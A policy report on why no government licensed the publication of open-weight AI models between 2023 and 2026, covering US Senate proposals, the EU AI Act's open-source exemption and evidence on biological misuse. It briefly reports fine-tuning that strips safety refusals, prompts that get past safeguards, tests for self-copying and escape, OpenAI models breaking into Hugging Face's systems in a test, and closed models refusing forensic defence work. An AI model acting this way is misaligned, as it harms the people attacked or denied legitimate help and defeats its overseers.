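# Why no government enacted a licensing regime for open-weight AI models, 2023–2026

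## Open weights, and what a licence to publish them would be

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed, and users reach them only through servers that the developer controls or approves. Between 2023 and 2026, legislators, officials and some AI developers proposed requiring government permission to release the most capable AI models. For an open-weight model, that would have meant permission to publish a set of files. Such proposals, or rules close to them, came up in the United States, the European Union, India and China, but no government appears to have enacted such a licensing regime.

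### What a downloaded copy allows

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, a comparatively short program and enough hardware can run the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the weights costs very little. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's trade-press article *Open weights, open questions*. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, although running a model this large takes far more hardware than most people own.

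Developers can release models to different degrees. A developer may keep a model to itself, offer it through a chat window or a programming interface, let customers adjust it on the developer's servers, publish the weights, or publish the weights along with the training data and code. For most models that people call open source, the developer publishes only the weights, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

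A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, so confidential records never leave the building and the developer never sees what the person types. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers, but it can also train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken it by accident. Few users need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and repost the model for others to download.

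Developers and hosting sites can stop further downloads of a published model, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that they cannot revoke the copies people already have, which users can pass on directly to one another. A takedown by a site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, is a real obstacle for casual users but does not stop a determined one. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw once for every user, while an open-weight developer, unable to recall flawed copies, can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

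The developer of a closed model can change it, restrict it or switch it off. This control is imperfect, because users find prompts that get past the safeguards and thieves might steal the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. The developer can also choose to publish the weights later, but it cannot undo publication.

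### Three tests for a licence

In the proposals of 2023–2026, a licence meant permission from a public authority. The word causes some confusion because developers also attach their own licences, which are private terms of use, to the weights they publish. Meta's terms for Llama 2, for instance, restrict its use by entities with more than 700 million monthly users. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that malicious users can ignore such terms.

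A government has a licensing regime for open weights if it has a rule that meets three conditions. The rule must be binding, so that a developer who ignores it breaks the law. It must require permission before release, so that the developer has to wait for a decision and cannot legally publish the weights if refused. And it must apply to publishing weights, either by naming them or by covering every way of releasing a model. A rule that covers only selling access to a chatbot would not apply to someone who posts the weights for free.

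Most of what governments have done falls short of licensing. Testing before release is often voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before they release it, but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as ComplexDiscovery reports. A duty to notify the government is binding, but a developer who has sent in the form may publish without waiting for approval. A duty to publish a safety plan requires the developer to set out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An authority might fine a developer for having no plan, or for breaking it, without ever having approved the model. Under liability law, a court makes the developer pay damages only after harm has occurred, and the prospect of paying them may or may not change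 what the developer publishes.

A power to stop a model after release comes close to a licence if the model is closed, because the developer can obey by switching off a server. The power is weak for open weights, because an authority can order the developer and hosting sites to take the files down, but people can keep using the copies they already have. A government can therefore prevent the use of an open model only before it is published, which is why the second test matters more for open weights than for closed models.

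The line between a licence and other rules is less firm in practice than on paper. A notification duty with a waiting period and a power to object would in effect be a licence. Other rules are not licences, because they require no permission, but they might still make open release impossible. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, places California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, in this group, because a developer could not have met its monitoring and post-release duties once copies of the model were out of its control. Heavy liability for what strangers do with a modified model could have a similar effect.

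### Why require permission, and why not

The argument for licensing starts from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. Regulators of many products can wait for evidence of harm and then order a recall, but anyone who wants to prevent harm from open weights has to act on a forecast. Governments also cannot rely on the developer's safeguards, because fine-tuning can remove them and a single release makes the model available to every kind of user at once, from hobbyists to well-funded states. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes several routes to misuse, including disinformation, fraudulent emails and attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the victims would have had no say in the release. Developers currently bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create, and the damage can spread beyond the country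 that allowed publication, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

Safeguards are harder to undo when a developer removes hazardous material from the training data, because the model never learns it and a later user has less to bring back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities.

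Some developers already stage their releases, though no law requires it. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the full weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. A licensing authority might have required similar steps. The argument for making them compulsory is that competitors can otherwise skip them.

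Opponents of licensing point to what people would lose if a government refused to license a model's release. Some research on the inner mechanisms of models requires the weights, and results obtained on a closed model become hard to reproduce when the company retires it. Open weights also let auditors and journalists check a developer's claims, and let small firms build on models they could never have afforded to train. If a handful of companies hold all the capable models, they alone decide what those models may do for everyone else. Open weights can also help defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading closed models refused to process the forensic data.

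Bommasani and colleagues also argued that the burden of licensing would fall hardest on open developers, who often have less money than the large closed companies, and that licensing would miss the harms for which the evidence was best. The image generators that people used to make child sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures take far less computing power to train than the large models that licensing proposals targeted, so a threshold based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) would not cover them.

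These benefits have limits, some of which defenders of openness concede. Kapoor and colleagues note that many research questions need the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold, and that open models do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips. Nobel and colleagues observe that large technology companies can also use openness to strengthen their position. More importantly, listing the benefits does not settle how dangerous a model would have to be before a government should refuse its publication.

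### Marginal risk

In December 2023 Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and Princeton, argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technologies such as search engines. A criminal might misuse an open model, for example, but have been able to do the same harm without it. Two months later an overlapping group, Kapoor and colleagues, set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the people who would carry it out, works out how large the risk is without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

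They applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. This did not make those studies wrong, but it left the marginal risk unproven. In their own trial runs, they found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws but a considerable one for fake intimate images of real people, so the procedure does not always favour openness. A US federal study of open weights took up the concept of marginal risk in 2024.

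Suppose, for example, that a novice attempts a dangerous task in biology, and that the chance of success is P(web) with a search engine, P(closed) with a closed model and P(open) with an open model. Ignoring how many people try and how much damage a success does, the marginal risk of the open model is P(open) − P(web) relative to the search engine and P(open) − P(closed) relative to the closed model.

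*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how closed models compare with the web. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others also had closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. A pooled analysis after the fact estimated that they did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

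By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on written problems, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. A likely reason for the gap is that keeping cells alive in a dish is a manual skill that is hard to learn from text.

Neither study measured an open model by itself, so the comparison with closed models rests mainly on benchmark scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI, the researchers' employer, was about to publish. Even after they fine-tuned it for biology, gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by only one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds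 that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the tests did not measure what a novice could do in a laboratory. Taken with the two human studies, the scores suggest that in mid-2025 an open model helped a novice roughly as much as a closed one did, and that both helped far more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

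The closed baseline, however, depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content, which made them close to open models with their safeguards removed. In the other study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If closed developers built better safeguards, P(closed) would fall and the marginal risk of open models would rise, even though the open models had not changed.

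Small increases in risk can also add up over repeated releases. If ten models in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by ten points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. Figures from 2025 also reveal little about a model like Kimi K3, which was about three points behind the strongest closed model on one capability index when its weights were released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models as unclear, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Because the evidence is so thin, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A licensing regime can place it on the developer, who must satisfy the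 authority before publishing, whereas Bommasani and colleagues in effect placed it on those who wanted restrictions.

### The absence of a licensing law

As of early December 2026, no known law passed all three tests. The closest is a draft export catalogue that China published in October 2026, which would require an export licence for some large models. If China adopts the catalogue in final form, this finding would need qualification.

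A search that finds no such law may still have missed one. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) compares the rules of the European Union, the United States and China, so it would miss a decree from anywhere else. It would also miss a ministry's unpublished instruction or an informal custom of asking officials first. It is safer to claim only that, in the four jurisdictions where such proposals or similar ones had a public hearing, none is known to have become a binding requirement to get permission before publishing weights.

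## Licensing proposals in the US Senate, 2023–2024

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Within days someone had posted the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download the weights without Meta's approval. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* reports that the model also appeared on the message board 4chan.

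### The letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They asked nine questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They wanted to know how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done since to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model only on its own servers, and whether it had any policy on when a model was too capable or too large to make public.

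The senators acknowledged that access to a full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit, and that concentrating AI expertise could entrench the companies that already dominate the industry. But they argued that the developer of a closed model can respond to abuse by changing it, whereas LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA. They reported that it would write a note in which a stranger poses as someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but not that criminals had gained much from it. The only use of the leaked model they cited was automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. Their more serious examples involved other models. They cited pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an open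 image generator, and phishing campaigns that used ChatGPT, a closed model. Four months after LLaMA's release there may have been little else to find, but the letter did not establish how much risk LLaMA had added.

When Meta released LLaMA, it said that access would help researchers make language models more robust and reduce bias, toxicity and misinformation. After the senators' letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's "commitment to an open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta also had a commercial motive. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to its success. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use them.

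The letter did not oblige Meta to stop, but Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called it a threat to open source and said that officials and closed competitors both found open developers an easy target. The letter did not mention licences, but the next day Hawley proposed requiring them for companies working on generative AI models, in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*.

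### Altman's licensing agency

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed licensing in testimony to the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023, three weeks before the letter. Asked what rules he would write, he called for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to the licence a company needs to build a nuclear power plant, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too.

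Altman also said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that Congress should not slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects. He said a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest way to decide which models need a license, although the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and that he was thinking of the far more powerful systems that might follow.

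Altman's exemption depended on how powerful a model was, not on how its developer released it. Open models below the threshold would not need a licence, though he thought some rules should still apply to them because smaller models can also cause great harm. Open models above it would need one, but he did not say whether an agency could ever license weights that it could not later recall.

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) he was less definite, and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration could be much less demanding, since a developer might only have to file information. He also said that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, in part to protect its intellectual property. A licence would therefore have required little change in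 how OpenAI released its models, but a company that published its weights might have been refused one.

The other two witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI, and no one from Meta testified. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration carries out before a drug goes on sale, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and did not think a new agency was needed. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

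The senators were friendlier to Altman than they usually are to technology executives. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal calling him "night and day compared to other CEOs". But they had doubts about an agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

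Two months later, 24 researchers gave a fuller rationale for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They identified three difficulties in regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting duties to keep the government informed, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was one option for enforcement, but they thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities. The alternative was a supervisory authority that could penalise companies for breaking the standards but would not need to approve their models first.

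Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law, and that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation. Their proposed standards also suited closed models better, because developers would have to keep monitoring a model after release and update its safeguards as new dangers emerged. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which mattered in the dispute that followed. It also included academics and staff of non-profit institutes, and not every author endorsed every claim.

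### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework for an AI law. The first item in the one-page text from Blumenthal's office is a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which answered part of the objection Hawley had raised in May.

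The framework did not specify exactly what the licence would permit. If the body licensed companies, as a state licenses doctors, a licensed developer might be able to publish any number of models without further approval. Licensing individual models would require a decision on each release, and only this arrangement would clearly let the government stop a particular set of weights from being made public. The framework required testing before deployment but did not say that anyone in government had to approve the results.

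The two senators also did not mention open source or published weights, although their letter three months earlier had been almost entirely about them. The licensing duty applied to developing a model, so a company in Meta's position would presumably have needed a licence however it planned to release its work. But the text refers only to companies, so it is unclear how the duty would apply to a university or a group of volunteers that trained a model, or to someone who downloaded one and fine-tuned it. The text contains no compute threshold and no exemption for small developers, although Altman had promised to spare them.

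Two other items might have affected open weights more than the licence. The senators wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Published weights are available in those countries too, so strict controls could have amounted to a ban on open release. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies whose models caused certain harms, but did not say whether the original developer would be liable for a version that someone else had modified.

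Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. The subcommittee discussed the framework at a hearing on 12 September, but no licensing bill based on it is known to have reached the Senate before that Congress ended in January 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define the key terms before an agency could license developers. The framework remained a list of aims, so committees never had a text to vote on.

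### The open-source coalition

By then opponents had begun to organise. On the day of the senators' letter to Meta, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay arguing that some executives were calling for regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in such start-ups.

Critics made the charge much more forcefully in the last days of October 2023. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open source. In a post on X, LeCun accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.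 He argued that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

On 31 October, a day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness. LeCun and Ng signed it, along with other researchers, open-source developers and civil-society figures. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. In December Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI development. IBM had told the Senate in May that it did not want a new agency.

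These allies had different reasons for opposing licensing. Mozilla and many of the academics cared about scrutiny and the distribution of power. Andreessen's firm had investments to protect, and Meta's strategy depended on giving models away. Much of the coalition was as self-interested as the companies it accused. LeCun worked for Meta, which had the most to lose from a licence for open weights. That does not make him wrong, so people's motives are of very little help in judging their arguments.

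### The Romney proposals

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, proposed a narrower framework. It covered only the largest and most advanced models, and only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office said that either an agency or a federal coordinating body would run the system, and invited comments until 17 May.

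The framework was more explicit about licensing than Blumenthal and Hawley's. A developer would have to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the licence's tier would determine how widely the developer could share the model. For example, the authority might license a low-risk model for open-source release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The framework would have met all three tests of a licensing regime for open weights if Congress had enacted it.

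The bill that followed was weaker on this point. Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the Senate on 19 December 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan as cosponsors. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. It would have applied to models that were accessible to users in the United States, had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. The bill covered open release, because its definition of "deploy" included "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

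Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to test it with an evaluation designed by the office, notify the office in writing and hand over the results. The head of the office could then choose to open a review, which could last up to 90 days from the acceptance of the notice. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the listed risks, it could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a model despite a prohibition faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

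The bill combined a duty to notify with a power to forbid. It did not expressly require developers to wait for the office's answer, although it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation. Unless those regulations added a compulsory waiting period, an open-weight developer could have given notice and published the next day, before a 90-day review was over. Without such a period, the bill would not have created a licence requirement for open weights.

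Two other provisions would have affected open models. The first had the office measure risk against a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. That resembles marginal risk, but it compares a model only with search engines and less powerful models. In the notation used earlier, this is close to P(open) − P(web), so it would not have counted in an open model's favour that a closed frontier model already gave the same help. The second provision defined developers to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Read literally, it would have required a hobbyist who adapted a large open model to run the government's evaluation before reposting it.

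The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and never came to a vote. It lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later, on 3 January 2025. Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

### How well the capture argument fits

The coalition's argument can mean that licensing would burden small developers so heavily that only rich companies could comply. Marcus described this danger at the May hearing, right after Altman asked the senators not to impose rules that only a company like his could handle. The argument can also mean that established companies would use the licence to stop a serious competitor from giving its models away.

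As a complaint about small developers, the argument is weak against the Romney bill. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six, to estimate training compute. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations,

or about half of one per cent of the bill's threshold. The model whose leak had alarmed the Senate would not have been covered. Even Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the company's own count, well under half the threshold. A start-up that could afford to pass 10²⁶ could probably also afford an evaluation. The hobbyist who fine-tunes a covered model is the exception, and a drafter could have fixed that with a few words.

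The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is more vulnerable to the charge that it favoured OpenAI. It named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence and had no exemption for small or open developers, at a time when several groups were trying to match GPT-4 with open models. Yet it is hard to see the framework as a favour to the company, because it would also have exposed AI companies to lawsuits, audits and disclosure duties, and the two senators had warned in their letter to Meta against entrenching the large technology companies.

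The argument is stronger when the competitor is large. In 2023 and 2024 Meta was the American company best placed to publish weights near the frontier. A compute threshold that exempted small developers would not have exempted Meta for long, since each generation of models took more compute to train. Once its models crossed the threshold, Meta could not have promised a regulator the continuing control that closed developers keep over their models. Even without lobbying, a regulator acting in good faith might therefore have refused open releases much more often than closed ones, which would have benefited closed companies whatever their motives.

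Supporters of licensing replied that a rule can benefit a company and still be justified. Drug approval favours companies that can pay for clinical trials, but few people conclude that drugs should go on sale untested. People with no model to sell also called for licences. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the non-profit research organisation RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime". Altman saw both benefits and dangers in having only a few companies at the frontier, one benefit being that the government would have fewer to watch. The coalition was worried about having so few companies. Exempting small developers could not resolve this, because the two sides disagreed about whether a few supervised companies are safer than many unsupervised ones.

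It is unclear how much the coalition affected the outcome. No committee voted on any of these proposals, so no senator had to choose between the two sides, and a bill introduced two weeks before the end of a Congress would have lapsed even without opposition. The companies' position was also changing. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). In his written testimony for OpenAI he added, "We want to open source very capable models." That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers of the largest models go through a federal evaluation programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). By then they could no longer count on support from Altman, whose earlier testimony had given rise to the idea.

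## The European Union's AI Act and its open-source exemption

The Senate proposals may have failed for lack of time or support, as none came to a vote, but the European Union had enough of both to pass a binding law. The European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states gave their final approval in May. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover those that developers give away as well as those they sell. They do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, although the EU has long required this kind of authorisation for new medicines.

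### From the Parliament's draft to the December deal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring, and was poorly suited to models that could serve almost any purpose. The Parliament tried to fix this in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Developers would have had to test a "foundation model", reduce its foreseeable risks, document it and register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The Parliament expressly applied these duties to models under free and open-source licences.

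Even this version did not require a licence. Developers would have judged for themselves whether they met the requirements, and could have released their models without official approval. The EU regulates toys and most machinery in much the same way. The manufacturer declares that the product complies, and the authorities check products already on sale.

The Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states' governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (TechInformed). Signing would be voluntary, but the commitments would bind companies that signed, according to The Decoder's *France,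 Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Signatories would publish technical sheets describing their models, their intended uses and the results of bias studies (Agence Europe). There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv (2023), which had a copy of the paper.

Critics replied that a code without outside checks or penalties would be little more than a statement of principles. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that excluding foundation models could make the Act a historic failure.

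The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 9 December. The three countries lost on the main point, because the Act puts legal duties on model developers and backs them with fines. But the heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models, and the Act kept a version of the code by letting developers follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

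### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

Journalists and commentators at the time traced the November paper to two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in a statement that month that the Act should remain a product-safety law about applications. He compared a model to a programming language, which governments do not regulate just because someone could write malware in it. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, also wanted rules for uses instead of models. Mistral also had good access to the French government through Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it.

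It is harder to show that the companies caused the governments to act. The paper made the same argument as Mensch, and the timing fits, but no known document shows that either company drafted it or that a government changed its mind at their request. Both governments also had their own reasons to want an AI industry. Two days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The lobbying probably helped, though any estimate of how much is an inference.

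Both companies argued that the law should leave foundation models alone, whether open or closed. That was a much larger request than the exemption that open-source developers received.

### What the exemption covers

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives every provider of a general-purpose model (in most cases its developer) four basic duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that open-source providers are exempt from two of them and, if based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply if the model presents "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

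| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | Yes |
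| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish information on its architecture and use as well as its weights. Llama 2 would probably not qualify, because its terms restrict the largest companies. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't either, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from high-revenue businesses that resell access to the model (ComplexDiscovery).

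The case for the two exemptions is that openness provides some of the same information as the required documentation, because a company that wants to build on an open model can examine and test it directly. The copyright duties remain because published weights do not show which books or images a developer used in training. Openness also does not prevent a terrorist from misusing a dangerous model, which is a reason to deny the exemptions to models that pose systemic risk.

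Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic-risk capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Romney's bill. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the bill would not have covered, is well above the EU's threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives about 10²³ operations as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The exemption therefore matters mostly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

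Exceeding the 10²⁵ compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools (European Commission). An efficient open model could therefore lose its exemption without crossing the threshold.

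### Notice without approval

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will (*Article 52*). Developers plan and reserve computing power well in advance, so they can often give notice before training ends (*Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Commission might therefore know of a large open model months before anyone can download it.

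A provider can argue to the Commission that its model should escape the systemic-risk label, but it does not have to wait for an answer before publishing the weights. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply, but the provider does not have to keep the weights private. Under the Act's preamble, the provider should also evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, but either its own staff or outsiders can run the tests, and no official has to approve the results. The Act is binding and covers the publication of weights, so it falls short of a licensing regime only because it does not require permission.

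The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the decision in similar terms in autumn 2026, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should of course not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Under a licensing regime, a regulator would also have had to make that judgement.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

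The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations of models, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

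The strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

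A recall would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. The Commission could also fine the developer, which might deter the next release.

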